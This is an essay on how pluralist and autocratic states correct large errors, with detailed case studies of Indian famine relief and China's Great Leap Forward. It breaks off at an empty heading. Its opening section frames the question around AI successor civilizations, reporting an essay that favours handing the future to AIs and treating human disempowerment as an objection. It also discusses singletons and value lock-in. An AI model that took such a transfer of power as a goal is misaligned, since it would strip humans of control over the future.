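# How centralized and pluralist states correct large errors, and what that suggests about AI successor civilizations

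## The question and the terms

Governments have made mistakes that killed or enslaved millions of people. Some dropped the policy within months, while others kept it for decades, long after people inside the state knew its effects. How a society distributes power may partly explain the difference. When many people share power, more of them can notice a disaster, publicize it and remove the officials responsible, but more of them can also block the remedy. When one ruler or party holds nearly all the power, critics run greater risks and bad news reaches the top slowly, but a ruler who changes his mind can change the policy at once. Either arrangement could plausibly speed or slow correction, so the question is largely a historical one. Six episodes bear on it: India's record with famine since 1947, the Great Leap Forward (the Chinese campaign of 1958–1962 that ended in mass starvation), forced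 resettlement in Tanzania, coerced birth control in India and China, the end of slavery and serfdom, and China's reforms after 1978.

People who write about artificial intelligence ask the same question, because some of them expect AIs to gain the power humans now hold, and a few would welcome it. A 2026 essay from Forethought, a research group, argues for eventually handing the future to AIs that reflect on morality, and treats human disempowerment as an objection to answer. Such AIs would need some political structure. The technologist Ramez Naam, in *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, contrasts a single all-powerful AI with a world of many AIs in many hands. He thinks history favours the plural world and puts the burden of proof on anyone who disagrees, but he doesn't name the catastrophes he has in mind. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) defends democracy for the far future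 partly because voters need only notice that things are going badly. The strength of claims like these depends on how well they read human history.

### Three meanings of "decentralized"

The word "decentralized" covers several arrangements, which researchers have often treated as one. In *Decentralization and the Quality of Government*, Treisman (2002) cites one study that found more perceived corruption in federal states and another that found less in countries with more fiscal decentralization, where local governments handle a larger share of public money. These findings don't conflict, because federalism and fiscal decentralization are different things. Treisman built eight indicators, for up to 166 countries, to separate the meanings. The three meanings that matter most for correcting very large errors concern administration, politics and rivalry.

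Administrative decentralization means that local officials decide things that a ministry in the capital would otherwise decide. The usual argument for it, which Treisman takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that local officials know local conditions. They may see a crop failing weeks before officials in the capital do. But they may not report it, since an official who owes his post to the capital may prefer to send good news.

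In politics, it means that citizens can criticize and remove their rulers. A pluralist regime is a state where voters can remove the rulers, opponents may organize and the press may criticize. An autocracy, such as a one-party state, is a state where voters cannot remove the rulers and the rulers can suppress criticism. Real states fall between these two types, and a pluralist regime can exclude whole groups, as the United States did with the people it enslaved.

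Rivalry means that several sovereign states exist side by side. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) explains that other states may overtake or invade a badly run one, some of its people may leave, foreign technology may spread to it, and a flourishing neighbour may give its reformers a model. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives two examples. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years because Germany lost a war. The paper also cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. Caplan's explanation is open to dispute, but in both examples the pressure came from abroad and did not depend on an election or a free press at home.

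Each of the three can exist without the others. Russia is formally a federation but is governed as an autocracy. *Federalism as a Tool of Autocratic Consolidation* (Aroney, Costa and Cunha, 2026) reports that Russia's president abolished direct elections for governors in 2004 and restored them in 2012 only with a filter that screens candidates for loyalty. In March 2022, soon after the invasion of Ukraine, a presidential decree made the governors responsible for prices, social services and mobilization. This left the regions with the unpopular burdens of a war they had no say in. The political scientist Irina Busygina observes in ZOiS's *Meet the Author* (2024) that modern autocracies copy a good deal from democracies. New Zealand is a unitary state but a free one, which is not unusual. The political scientist Arend Lijphart's set of thirty-six democracies, which *Federalism as Compared to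 What?* discusses, includes both federal and unitary countries. Eighteenth-century Europe had plenty of rivalry between states, though hardly any of its subjects could vote a ruler out.

A comparison of pluralist regimes with autocracies therefore covers pluralism only in the political sense. It cannot by itself show that federalism or a world of many states corrects errors.

Free societies also differ politically in how many actors can block a decision. Treisman draws on the political scientist George Tsebelis, who argued that every additional actor with a veto makes the status quo harder to change, whether it is good or bad. In Treisman's own data, countries that gave regional interests an entrenched say in national decisions did worse at vaccinating babies and at providing paved roads, clean water and sanitation. These are correlations, and they concern routine services rather than large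 errors such as famine or slavery. Still, they give some reason to doubt that spreading power more widely always speeds correction. The power to remove a government may help correct errors even where the power to block its decisions gets in the way.

### Two kinds of error

An error of means is a policy that fails to achieve its makers' own aims, such as a farm plan that causes famine. An error of value is a wrong aim, or a failure to consider some of those affected, that the policy's makers do not see as an error.

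The organizational theorist Chris Argyris drew a closely related distinction in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (1982). Single-loop learning means correcting departures from a setting, as a thermostat does when it turns the heat on and off to keep a room at 68 degrees. Double-loop learning means questioning whether 68 is the right setting, which a thermostat cannot do. Nearly all the learning Argyris saw in organizations was single-loop.

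Argyris added that errors become much harder to correct not only when the underlying aims need re-examination, but also when some person or department is going to get into trouble. So an error of means can also be hard to correct. A minister may sincerely want a good harvest and still hide a bad one if the plan was his. Argyris described a large newspaper whose senior managers competed with one another and hoped that a new structure and a tighter financial reporting system would fix the resulting problems. After a year some errors had gone, but the difficult ones were now hidden inside the new system. One newspaper is weak evidence about states, but it illustrates why more reporting need not produce more honesty.

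With errors of value, by contrast, nothing seems to go wrong. Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that most societies have committed grave wrongs on a large scale while thinking well of themselves. The Romans took pride in having abolished human sacrifice but still crucified people and owned slaves. Williams grants that slaveholders in the American South were right that abolition would damage their economy and disrupt their way of life, but they were mistaken to think these harms could outweigh the wrong of slavery. A government that tracks only output and revenue will not detect such an error, because those measures leave out the harm to the victims.

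The two kinds can mix. Williams imagines two men who call for the murder of Jews. One believes that genocide is a just punishment, and the other believes in a Jewish conspiracy against civilization. Williams considers them equally guilty, but one may be easier to correct. Evidence could in principle change the second man's mind, since his belief is about a matter of fact, but it gives the first nothing to revise. In many large historical errors, the plan rested on false beliefs and the planners gave little weight to the people it harmed.

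### Four steps and five questions

Correction has four steps: detection (someone knows about the error), admission (those in power accept it), reversal (the policy stops) and prevention (the policy does not return). Williams uses two stages, recognition and implementation, but recognition covers both detection and admission, and many people have died because of the gap between them. In his example, a philosopher knows that conscious beings deserve protection, a scientist knows that dolphins are conscious, and an engineer knows how to make nets that spare them. No dolphin benefits until somebody combines this knowledge and gets it to the fishermen, or to a legislature with power over them. In a state, the equivalent gap is between the district doctor who counts famine deaths and the leader who can release grain.

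The rival claims about power also concern different steps. One would expect a free press to help most with detection, and elections to help with admission, since a new government can admit its predecessor's mistakes with little damage to itself. It is less clear which system is better at reversal, because an autocrat faces fewer vetoes. The United States wrote its ban on alcohol into the constitution in 1919, so a later majority in Congress could not simply repeal it after seeing the results, and the ban lasted until 1933. One would expect autocracies to be worse at prevention, because a ruler who can end a policy by decree can also bring it back by decree, and so can the next ruler. The history may well contradict some of these expectations.

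To compare one episode with another, it helps to ask the same five questions of each:

- Who knew?
- When did those in power accept it?
- How long did reversal take?
- What did the error cost? For a famine the usual measure is excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years.
- What finally forced the change?

The last question determines whether the regime gets credit for the correction. It does if it permitted the newspaper campaign or election defeat that ended the policy. If a foreign army or the leader's death ended the policy, the regime did not correct the error, however quickly things improved afterwards.

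Errors of means are easier to date than errors of value. A famine can be dated from the first bad harvest, and its detection from the first alarmed report. Slavery had critics for centuries before any parliament voted against it, so the date it was detected as an error depends on whose judgement we use, and for most of that time enslaved people had no way to make theirs count.

### Singleton, successor civilization, lock-in

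Three further terms come from writing about the far future. A singleton, in Bostrom's sense, is a world with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent threats to its rule. It need not be an autocracy. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world republic or a world ruled by a sufficiently powerful machine. A singleton may also contain groups with very different aims. Because it has no rivals, it faces none of the outside pressures on a bad state that Bostrom lists. There is nowhere to emigrate to and no neighbour to copy. He weighs this danger against gains such as an end to arms races, and suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies inside it.

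An AI successor civilization is a society of AIs that has replaced humans as the holders of power over the future. It might be a singleton or consist of many independent powers. In the podcast interview *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, from The Trajectory, Joe Carlsmith, who works on AI and moral philosophy, also speaks of a successor as a civilization rather than a single entity. But he means a civilization in which AI tools help people become wiser rather than replace them.

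Lock-in is a point after which the range of values that powerful actors might ever hold becomes much narrower. This definition follows Finnveden and colleagues, who prefer it to the philosopher Toby Ord's, on which lock-in occurs when key aspects of a civilization become almost impossible to change. They point out that it is hard to say for whom a change is impossible if the civilization's members were designed to dislike it. They concede that their own definition does not distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of a society that has thought for a long time and would still listen to an argument.

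Lock-in matters to error correction because it can make an error of value permanent. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, an essay on AI, uses the hypothetical example of the Romans fixing their morals in place two thousand years ago. Elected politicians can also try to put an error beyond correction, as the United States Congress did on a smaller scale when it passed the Corwin Amendment in 1861. As Williams recounts, the amendment would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked any later amendment on the subject. Its supporters had an understandable motive, since they hoped to prevent a civil war, but it failed because too few states ratified it.

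### The trouble with famous cases

Six episodes are a small sample, and they are famous because they were terrible or because they ended well. Political scientists have criticized this way of choosing evidence. Geddes, in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), took three well-regarded studies that had selected countries by their outcomes and retested their arguments on countries selected without regard to outcome. The conclusions changed every time. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) ran computer simulations of case comparisons and found that some rules for choosing cases are far more reliable than others. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, argue that selection bias should worry even researchers who want only to explain the cases at hand and do not care whether their findings generalize.

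Here the bias could favor either kind of state. Historians have little to write about when an autocrat quietly drops a bad policy after six weeks, so famous disasters may make autocracies look worse than they are. But autocracies can also hide disasters, so some may be missing from the list.

Countries with different regime types also tend to differ in other ways that affect famine deaths. Pluralist regimes tend to be richer, and a rich country can buy grain. War destroys harvests under any form of government. Foreign aid may arrive in one famine and not in another for diplomatic reasons. When two countries differ in all these respects, we cannot tell from their death tolls how much of the difference was due to elections. Comparing one country before and after a change in how its rulers governed removes some of this difficulty, though wealth and leaders also change over time. Detailed records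 are often better evidence, such as a dated report that reached a minister and a record of what the minister did the following week.

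## India since 1947: famine, elections and the press

India is the standard evidence for the claim that democracy prevents famine. In 1943, under British rule, a famine in Bengal killed about three million people. India became independent in 1947, and although it stayed very poor and its harvests kept failing, it has had no famine close to that size since. The economist Amartya Sen concluded from this and other cases that "there has never been a famine in a functioning multiparty democracy" (*Development as Freedom*, 1999).

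Sen made a weaker claim in 1994, that no "substantial" famine has ever occurred under a democratic government with a relatively free press (quoted in Plümper and Neumayer, 2007, *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid*). One small famine in a democracy would refute the 1999 sentence but not the 1994 one. The word "functioning" also lets a defender reply that a democracy which let people starve was not functioning. Sen uses "famine" to mean a sudden eruption of severe deprivation, so his claim does not cover hunger that continues year after year.

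The claim relies on two mechanisms. A free press can report that a district is starving even when its officials would rather keep quiet, and elections give the government a reason to act on those reports. *Does Democracy Avert Famine?* (Massing, 2003) quotes Sen as saying that democratic governments "have to win elections and face public criticism". Neither mechanism is very effective alone, because a minister who cannot lose office can ignore the newspapers, and voters cannot punish a failure they have never heard of.

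Sen had already applied the argument to China in "How Is India Doing?" (The New York Review of Books, December 1982). The lower of the two estimates he cites for China's famine of 1959–61 is 16.5 million deaths, and the extent of the famine didn't become known for nearly twenty years. He argued that a fraction of that toll in India would have caused an immediate storm in the newspapers and parliament, and that the government would almost certainly have had to resign.

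### The Famine Codes

A rival explanation is that India had learned to prevent famine before it became a democracy. The economist Jean Dreze, in *Famine Prevention in India* (1988), gives much of the credit to a commission that the British administration set up after a series of disasters. The commission reported in 1880, and the provinces then adopted Famine Codes, which were standing instructions to local officials.

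When the rains failed, work in the fields stopped and labourers lost their wages, but there was usually grain for sale elsewhere in the country. A British official had described such famines in 1861 as "rather famines of work than of food". Under the codes, the state would therefore offer a job near home to anyone who came forward. People would build roads or dig canals for a cash wage just large enough to live on, and traders would bring in grain by rail because the labourers could now pay for it. The work was hard and the pay was poor, so few people would take it unless they needed it, and officials did not have to investigate millions of applicants, which would have been impossible. People unable to work received free relief. The codes also listed warning signs, such as failed crops, rising prices, unusual migration and families selling their possessions. When these signs appeared, officials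 had a duty to declare a famine, and the declaration started the relief measures.

Large famines had been frequent in the twenty years before 1880. Between 1880 and 1896 the administration was very successful at keeping local crop failures from turning into famines. It then failed badly in 1896–97 and 1899–1900, when harvests collapsed across most of the country. Dreze blames relief wages that were far too low and a refusal to stop grain exports or arrange imports. After 1900 there were few famines until the Bengal famine of 1943. Greater food production cannot explain this, because grain output per head fell by about a third between the 1890s and the early 1940s, according to official figures.

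Much of the decline in famines came before democracy, while Indian voters had no way to remove the government in Delhi. A common summary of Sen's case, repeated in a book extract on ThePrint, is therefore misleading in claiming that famines ended abruptly when democracy arrived. The earlier decline also weakens the simple comparison of India before and after 1947. If the late colonial state had only one catastrophic famine in more than forty years, a few decades without one after independence might be partly luck.

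The one catastrophe came in Bengal in 1943, although the food supply was comparatively good and the province had a famine code. Officials deliberately ignored the code for political reasons, and Dreze thinks this may account for a large part of the deaths. The codes set out what officials should do, but people outside the administration could not make them do it. Dreze thinks independence turned what he calls a "real but weak commitment" into a political compulsion. On this view the two explanations are compatible, because the codes gave officials a method and elections gave them a reason to use it. The droughts of 1966–67 and 1970–73 are the best tests of whether independence had this effect.

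### Bihar, 1966–67

India's grain output fell nearly 20 per cent below its recent average two years running, a failure on a scale the country had not seen since 1899–1900. Bihar, one of the poorest states, with more than 50 million people, harvested about half its normal crop in 1966–67, and the districts of Patna and Gaya harvested about a fifth of theirs. Even after massive imports, the state had roughly 30 per cent less grain per head than usual. Surveys in parts of south Bihar found that people's daily intake had dropped from 2,200 calories to nearly 1,200.

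The main crop failed in the second half of 1966, and critics of the government soon alleged that people were starving to death. Officials eventually acknowledged 2,353 such allegations across India, almost half of them from Bihar. At one point the government admitted 217 starvation deaths, but it later said these people had committed suicide by "voluntary starvation". Dreze writes that such disputes, though the official side could be absurd, gave public pressure a focus and helped push governments to act.

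The state was then slow to admit that there was a famine. Dreze estimates that it had met its own conditions for declaring one by late February 1967, if not earlier, but it did not do so until 20 April. That was about two months before the monsoon, which makes relief works very hard to run. He calls the reasons for the delay entirely political.

Plümper and Neumayer describe the politics, relying on a detailed study by the political scientist Paul Brass. The central government at first would not accept that the crisis was severe and withheld help, because it regarded the state government as incompetent and out of favour, even though the Congress party ran both. The state government refused to declare a famine before an election, which it lost, and the new government declared one. Plümper and Neumayer date this election to November 1967, but India voted in February 1967. Their date must be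 a slip, since on their own account the election came before the declaration.

This is awkward for Sen's theory but does not simply refute it. The coming election gave ministers a reason to avoid the word "famine", the opposite of what the theory predicts. The election then replaced them with people who could use the word without blaming themselves. We also cannot be sure that voters were punishing the old government for the hunger, because Congress lost power in several other states that year.

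Before the declaration, the state opened relief works in October 1966 and started free relief in December, but the works employed only 228,000 people in January. In one survey, people in Bihar named the months that had been hard. November, December and January each drew more than 360 responses, February drew 82, and April, when the state declared a famine, drew 12. The worst months had passed before large-scale relief began. That relief consisted mainly of free meals, which the charity CARE and the United Nations children's agency UNICEF were providing to nearly four million people by April. Under the code, public works were supposed to be the main form of relief, but they employed about 450,000 people on average in the first half of 1967. Dreze suspects that many people who wanted work never got it.

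About 2.5 million tons of grain reached the affected regions, roughly half of what the state had asked for, and most of it was American food aid rather than grain from other parts of India. The central government had banned private trade in grain between zones of the country. By August 1967 coarse rice cost more than four times as much in Bihar as in the northern state of Haryana, a gap that traders would normally have narrowed. Plümper and Neumayer find it hard to say whether the Indian government would have prevented a much higher death toll without the American grain.

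Nobody knows how many people died. A new sample registration scheme recorded no noticeable rise in deaths for Bihar as a whole. The ordinary death registers did show a rise, with 11.4 deaths per thousand people in 1966, 13.9 in 1967 and 10.4 in 1968. Plümper and Neumayer use the registers to estimate 1 excess death per thousand in 1966 and 3.5 in 1967, which comes to 50,000 and 175,000 deaths in a population of about 50 million. These figures implicitly treat 1968 as a normal year, which is doubtful. In Gaya the registered death rate fell from 24.6 in 1967 to 8.1 in 1968, a drop so steep that poor record-keeping probably explains part of it. The demographers Tim Dyson and Arup Maharatna consider the registers too flawed to show whether famine killed a large number of people, although registered infant deaths did rise more in the worst-hit districts.

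The official claim that nobody starved is not believable. Doctors selected 49 patients for close study because they had the swelling that comes with starvation, and five of them died in hospital. But even the highest of these estimates is less than a tenth of the toll in 1943 in Bengal, which had a broadly similar population. India avoided a catastrophe in Bihar, but whether it avoided a famine depends on how many deaths count as "substantial".

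### Maharashtra, 1970–73

The western state of Maharashtra, also with more than 50 million people, had three bad years in a row. By 1972–73 its cereal output was less than half the level of five years earlier. It received little help from abroad, and this time the state used the old method of relief works on a very large scale. The works employed nearly five million people a day at their peak in May 1973, and provided about a billion days of employment over twelve months. Relative to population, attendance in the first half of 1973 was nearly eight times what it had been in Bihar.

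Relief came late in some places. In the villages covered by one careful survey, work was available to everyone who wanted it only from October 1972, well into the third year of drought. A day's pay was also meagre, slightly less than the price of a kilogram of grain. But when Dreze asked administrators, voluntary workers and villagers whether the state had kept its promise of work for all, the great majority said it largely had.

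Here the press and the politicians behaved much as Sen's theory predicts. National newspapers covered the drought closely, and members of the state legislature asked 696 questions about it in 1973 alone. Local politicians wanted credit for bringing relief works to their villages, and ambitious young district officials saw a chance to distinguish themselves. Labourers, especially women, also applied a kind of pressure that Sen's two mechanisms leave out. They regarded work as their right and were prepared to stop an official's jeep or surround his office to get it. They could do this without waiting for an election, but they needed a state that would let them protest.

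The government had again banned private grain trade between states, and it promised each person 12 kilograms of grain a month through ration shops. The shops supplied 2.7 kilograms in 1972 and 3.8 in 1973. Traders smuggled in much of the rest because relief workers had cash wages to spend, an effect nobody had planned, and officials let them. Grain was still short, but the shortage fell on nearly everyone. In the ten worst-hit districts, the share of rural people eating more than 15 kilograms of cereals a month fell from 39 per cent before the drought to 16 per cent at its height. Landowning families went without food to keep their land and animals, while the wages protected the labourers who had traditionally died in Indian famines.

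The results were much better than in Bihar. In the worst areas of Maharashtra, doctors found no clinical sign of malnutrition in 69 per cent of the young children they examined, against 38 per cent in Bihar. Dreze concludes that deaths rose little if at all. He prefers a death rate of 13.1 per thousand for rural Maharashtra in 1973, slightly below the rates for the two previous years. But another official bulletin gives 15.6, with a warning to treat it with caution. In a rural population of about 35 million, the difference between the two rates is nearly 90,000 deaths, so the success is less certain than its reputation suggests. Some scholars think the drought killed people.

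Maharashtra and Bihar both had elections, newspapers and a famine code, so none of these explains why Maharashtra did so much better. Maharashtra had a stronger administration and an unusual number of active voluntary groups, while Bihar's administration was notorious for corruption. Democracy seems to have made it hard for a government to ignore a famine indefinitely, but how soon and how well the government acted depended on other things.

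### Famine deaths across countries

Plümper and Neumayer offer a theory of why an elected government might hesitate to help the hungry. Buying grain at home raises prices for other consumers, and taxpayers pay for grain bought abroad. A government that wants to stay in power compares the support it would lose by acting with the support it would lose by doing nothing, and it may do nothing if the victims are few and politically weak. Autocracies face the same choice, but they can help only the members of the elite who have suffered. A democratic government that acts has to satisfy too many voters to do that, so it tends to help everyone affected. Foreign food aid makes the choice easier because somebody else pays, which fits what happened in Bihar.

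They tested this on 130 countries outside the developed world from 1972 to 2000. Their data contain 35 deadly famines. The nine in democracies killed an average of about 43,000 people each, and the 26 in autocracies about 82,000.

Each of these averages depends heavily on one famine. Sudan's famine of 1988, under a parliamentary government, killed an estimated 250,000 people, and Bangladesh's in 1974 killed an estimated 1.5 million. Without those two, the averages fall to about 17,000 for democracies and 25,000 for autocracies. But North Korea is missing because data on its other characteristics were unavailable. Counting its famine of the 1990s as a single event, even at the low estimate of 600,000 deaths, would raise the average for autocracies to about 100,000. China's famine was too early to be included.

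Deadly famines were also not much rarer in the democracies. Slightly under a third of the countries counted as democratic, and they had about a quarter of the famines. This comparison may understate the democracies' advantage, since 23 of the 35 famines killed fewer than 1,000 people and an autocracy can more easily hide a famine of that size. Still, it is evidence against the strong version of Sen's claim.

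Plümper and Neumayer make a better comparison by controlling for wealth, population and civil war. Their statistical model is designed for data in which nearly every country has no famine deaths in a given year and a few have a great many. Each step up a seven-point scale of political rights was associated with less than half as many expected deaths. A second measure of democracy gave a weaker result, which was no longer statistically significant in a simpler version of the model. The clearest finding is that when a famine affected a large share of the population, extra food aid reduced deaths in both democracies and autocracies, but the effect was about four times as strong in democracies. Without aid, the model predicts many deaths in democracies too. All of these results depend on rough estimates of famine deaths.

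A more recent comparison, the World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* (2025), looks at the press rather than elections. In it, the famine scholar Alex de Waal plots famines since 1900 against a freedom of expression score from 0 to 1. He first takes India and six other countries that feature in the debate over Sen's claim. They include Malawi and Niger, two poor countries that had food crises under elected governments and that the political scientist Olivier Rubin has studied as possible counterexamples. In this group, every famine at a score of 0.5 or above killed fewer than 100,000 people, except the one in southern Sudan in 1988. De Waal suggests two explanations for the exceptions to Sen's claim. Malawi's government could do little because it had almost no freedom to set economic policy. In Niger and India, some scholars argue, the victims belonged to groups that mattered less politically.

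De Waal then adds the other famines in his data. Few struck countries with above-average freedom of expression, and nearly all of those few fall into two groups. Some occurred in states that had collapsed or could barely function, such as Somalia and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Others struck a minority that the authorities were targeting, as in Tigray in Ethiopia, north-eastern Nigeria and Gaza. Madagascar, where a long drought caused a smaller crisis, fits neither group.

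De Waal's charts do not justify his view that Sen's hypothesis is confirmed, because they do not account for wealth or war. Some of the censorship may also be a result of the famine, since a government that is starving people has good reason to silence the press. His explanations for the exceptions are more useful than the overall pattern. Publicity did not save people in Gaza or Tigray, where the authorities already knew about the hunger and had helped to cause it. Sen's mechanisms depend on a government that can act and that stands to lose something if the victims die. The second condition held only partly in Bihar in 1966.

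### The hunger that India tolerated

Sen qualified his account of India's success, writing that the Indian system prevents famine but allows hunger that draws little public attention. In The New York Review of Books, he estimated that at least a third of India's rural population regularly went to bed hungry. Life expectancy was 52 years in India, compared with between 64 and 69 in China.

In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Jean Dreze and Amartya Sen compared India's death rate of 12 per thousand with China's rate of 7. Applied to India's 1986 population of 781 million, the difference comes to 3.9 million extra deaths a year. At that rate, India had more extra deaths every eight years than China had in its great famine.

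The comparison counts deaths from every cause, including diseases that better clinics or cleaner water would have prevented, though people often repeat it as if India's chronic hunger alone had killed all these people. It also measures India against a country that was unusually good at keeping poor people alive in the 1980s, and a different neighbour would give a different figure. It still shows that a political system can be very good at preventing one kind of mass death while tolerating another that is at least as large.

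Sri Lanka's example suggests that India did not have to accept its slow deaths to remain free. Sri Lanka also held elections, was about as poor as India, and had about as much food per person. It distributed subsidized or free rice for no more than 5 per cent of national income, and its life expectancy was about 66. India could have afforded a similar programme, and its voters could have demanded one.

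India's press and elections did not end chronic hunger, partly because chronic hunger is not news. A famine is a sudden departure from normal life, and a reporter can photograph it. When a child who has been underfed for years dies of an infection, the death looks like any other death from infection, and the hunger shows up only in statistics. Even within families the damage can be hard to see. When Sen studied the effects of the 1978 floods in West Bengal, he found severe malnutrition about 60 per cent more common among girls under five than among boys.

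Voters also find it harder to blame a government for chronic hunger than for a famine. A famine begins and ends within one government's term, while chronic hunger was there before the government took office and would probably be there under its opponents. Famine relief in Maharashtra cost about 1,500 million rupees for the worst year and could stop when the rains came, but feeding a third of the countryside properly would have meant permanent spending, much of it at the expense of people with more influence. India was also especially sensitive to famine because British rule had begun with one and ended with another, according to *amartya sen on china and india* (2013), a blog post that appears to record Sen speaking. A new famine therefore became a political issue at once.

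None of this fully explains why so many hungry people, all of whom had the vote, got so little from it. They were not passive, since Indian voters removed Indira Gandhi in 1977 after she had suspended civil liberties. Sen argues in The New York Review of Books that the leaders of every party, from the far right to the far left, came from the same elite, which would not tolerate a famine but gave ordinary hunger a low priority. If he is right, the persistence of hunger was closer to an error of value than to an error of means, because policymakers did not regard it as a failure. Voters could change the government without being offered a different policy. The state of Kerala is a partial exception. The division between the elite and everyone else had long been challenged there, the state had elected a communist government in 1957, and its people lived nearly as long as Sri Lankans.

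## China 1958–1962: the Great Leap Forward

The Great Leap Forward was a campaign to industrialize China quickly by mobilizing its peasants, and it led to the deadliest famine on record. China's government let the famine continue for more than a year after its own defence minister had criticized the policies behind it, whereas India's elected governments were sometimes slow to act on a famine but could not ignore one for long. The campaign was mainly an error of means, because Mao Zedong, the chairman of the Communist Party, wanted more steel and grain, and a collapsing harvest was a failure by his own standards. Even so, the government corrected the error late and never fully admitted it.

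### Communes, steel and an imaginary harvest

In November 1957 Mao proposed that China should overtake Britain in industrial production within fifteen years. China had little capital but hundreds of millions of peasants, so the party planned to use their labour in place of machinery. During 1958 it merged village cooperatives into people's communes, which typically had about 5,000 households. By November the communes included 99 per cent of the rural population, according to Xizhe Peng's *Demographic Consequences of the Great Leap Forward in China's Provinces* (1987). The commune owned the land, managed the work and held the grain, and its members ate in mess halls. Families could no longer keep their own reserves of food, so if the commune's store ran out, only the state could help them.

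Officials also moved millions of people, usually the best workers, from farming to digging coal and smelting iron in backyard furnaces. Much of the iron was useless. The number of farm workers for every industrial worker fell from almost fourteen in 1957 to three and a half in 1958.

The 1958 harvest was good, at about 200 million tons. But officials were competing to prove their commitment, and at one point the provinces' reports added up to 500 million tons. The government first published a figure of 375 million, nearly twice the previous year's harvest. The leaders concluded that China had solved its food problem and told the communes to plant less grain. The area under grain shrank by 14 per cent in 1959. The demographer Peng estimates that this reduced output by about 26 million tons, enough by itself to account for the whole drop in that year's harvest.

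The government blamed the famine on the weather, but natural disasters affected 9.6 per cent of China's sown land in 1959, the same share as in the two years before the Leap. The weather was worse in the next two years. *The Ripple that Drowns?* (Ó Gráda 2007) reports an index by the economist Y. Y. Kueh that attributes 72 per cent of the shortfall in yields in 1960 to weather, and all of it in 1961. But deaths peaked in the spring of 1960, when villagers were living on what remained of the 1959 harvest.

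The state also took more of that harvest. China produced 25 million tons less grain in 1959 than in 1957, but the state collected 19 million tons more. After selling some back to the countryside, it kept 28 per cent of the crop, compared with about 16 per cent before the Leap. Much of this grain went to the cities, whose population had grown by 24 million in two years, and some went abroad. Kasahara and Li (2019), in *Grain Exports and the Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, calculate that exports rose from 1.9 million tons in 1957 to 4.1 million in 1959, because the government wanted foreign currency to repay Soviet loans and buy industrial equipment.

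### The first warnings

The party detected the hunger early. *Zhou Xun (ed), The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962* (Bernstein 2013), a review of a collection of party documents, describes a summary of telephone reports that the Central Committee's office circulated on 25 April 1958. Sixteen provinces and regions had acute food shortages or starvation. In Anhui, in eastern China, 1.3 million people had no food supplies, and officials in Gansu, in the north-west, reported 795 deaths since December. These shortages went well beyond the spring shortages that were normal in rural China. The summary blamed local officials for not uncovering the problem. It mentioned their fear of being called "rightists", but did not address whether the campaign against rightists was making them collect too much grain.

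In October 1958 Mao expressed concern that 40,000 people had starved to death in the south-western province of Yunnan. *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (Bernstein 2006) describes how he then condemned the practice of working peasants to exhaustion without enough food or rest. He recognized that political pressure was leading officials to pursue output at the expense of people's lives. He demanded that they stop the abuses, but would not accept that this required abandoning the Leap. In spring 1959 he worried about 25.2 million people at risk of starvation.

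By the spring of 1959, Mao knew that the Great Leap Forward was killing people and had told other leaders so. He had admitted that the policy had faults, but not that it was a mistake.

### Lushan

When party leaders met at the mountain resort of Lushan in July 1959, many expected to continue moderating the Leap. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a private letter that praised the Leap's achievements before criticizing the exaggerated reports and the waste of the steel drive. In *Great Leap into Famine*, Ó Gráda (2011) observes that Peng was protesting less about famine than about the follies of the Leap's first phase. He was nevertheless the only senior leader known to have raised the possibility of famine.

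Mao had Peng Dehuai's letter circulated, denounced it as an assault on the party's policy, and removed Peng from his post. In the new campaign against rightists that followed, the party labelled 3.65 million officials as rightists. In May 1961 it conceded that 70 per cent of them had been wrongly labelled.

This was especially harmful because the leaders at Lushan still had about three months to lower the quotas before the state collected grain in October and November, after the autumn harvest. They did not, so officials who had reported nonexistent grain had to find it. These officials tortured villagers, whom they accused of hiding it, and junior officials who were reluctant to join in. In Shizhu County, in Sichuan province, one commune's party secretary announced that anyone who would not take part in the beatings was a rightist. Death rates in his commune ranged from 20 to 50 per cent.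 *Tombstone*, in the London Review of Books, recounts that most starving people who tried to leave for the cities failed, because militiamen stopped them on the roads and beat them.

### The retreat

The government did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960. It sent recent migrants back from the cities to the fields, cut urban rations, and let families cook at home and grow sweet potatoes for themselves. The turning point came in October, when Mao received a report from Xinyang, a prefecture in the central province of Henan. Hunger and violence had killed 1.05 million people there, 14 per cent of the population. The report visibly shook him. He blamed class enemies among the lower officials and sent investigators to the provinces. In 1961 the state moved large amounts of grain into the countryside, and China became a net grain importer.

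About fifteen months had passed since Lushan. The long delay was in admitting the error. Once Mao changed his mind, the reversal was fairly quick, as one would expect in a state where nobody could veto his decision.

Liu Shaoqi, China's head of state, learned the truth about the Leap when he visited his home village in Hunan in the spring of 1961. The visit turned him from a supporter of the Leap into a fierce critic. Peasants there told him that the disaster was three parts natural and seven parts man-made. Liu repeated the phrase in January 1962 at the Seven Thousand Cadres Conference, a meeting in Beijing of officials from every level of the party, where Mao made a limited self-criticism. The conference was the closest the party came to a full admission in Mao's lifetime, but it did not clear Peng Dehuai, and Mao remained chairman.

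China did more to prevent another famine than one might expect. The state cut its share of the harvest from almost 30 per cent at the peak to about 10 per cent by 1965. China kept importing grain, did not revive the most extreme policies of the Leap, and had no further famine. But the party told the public that bad weather and corrupt local officials had caused the disaster, and according to the International Herald Tribune's *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* (2010), it still usually blamed the weather half a century later. The leaders had learned to take less grain, but nothing prevented Mao from silencing his critics again. In 1966 he launched the Cultural Revolution, during which Liu was purged and died in custody.

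### What the delay cost

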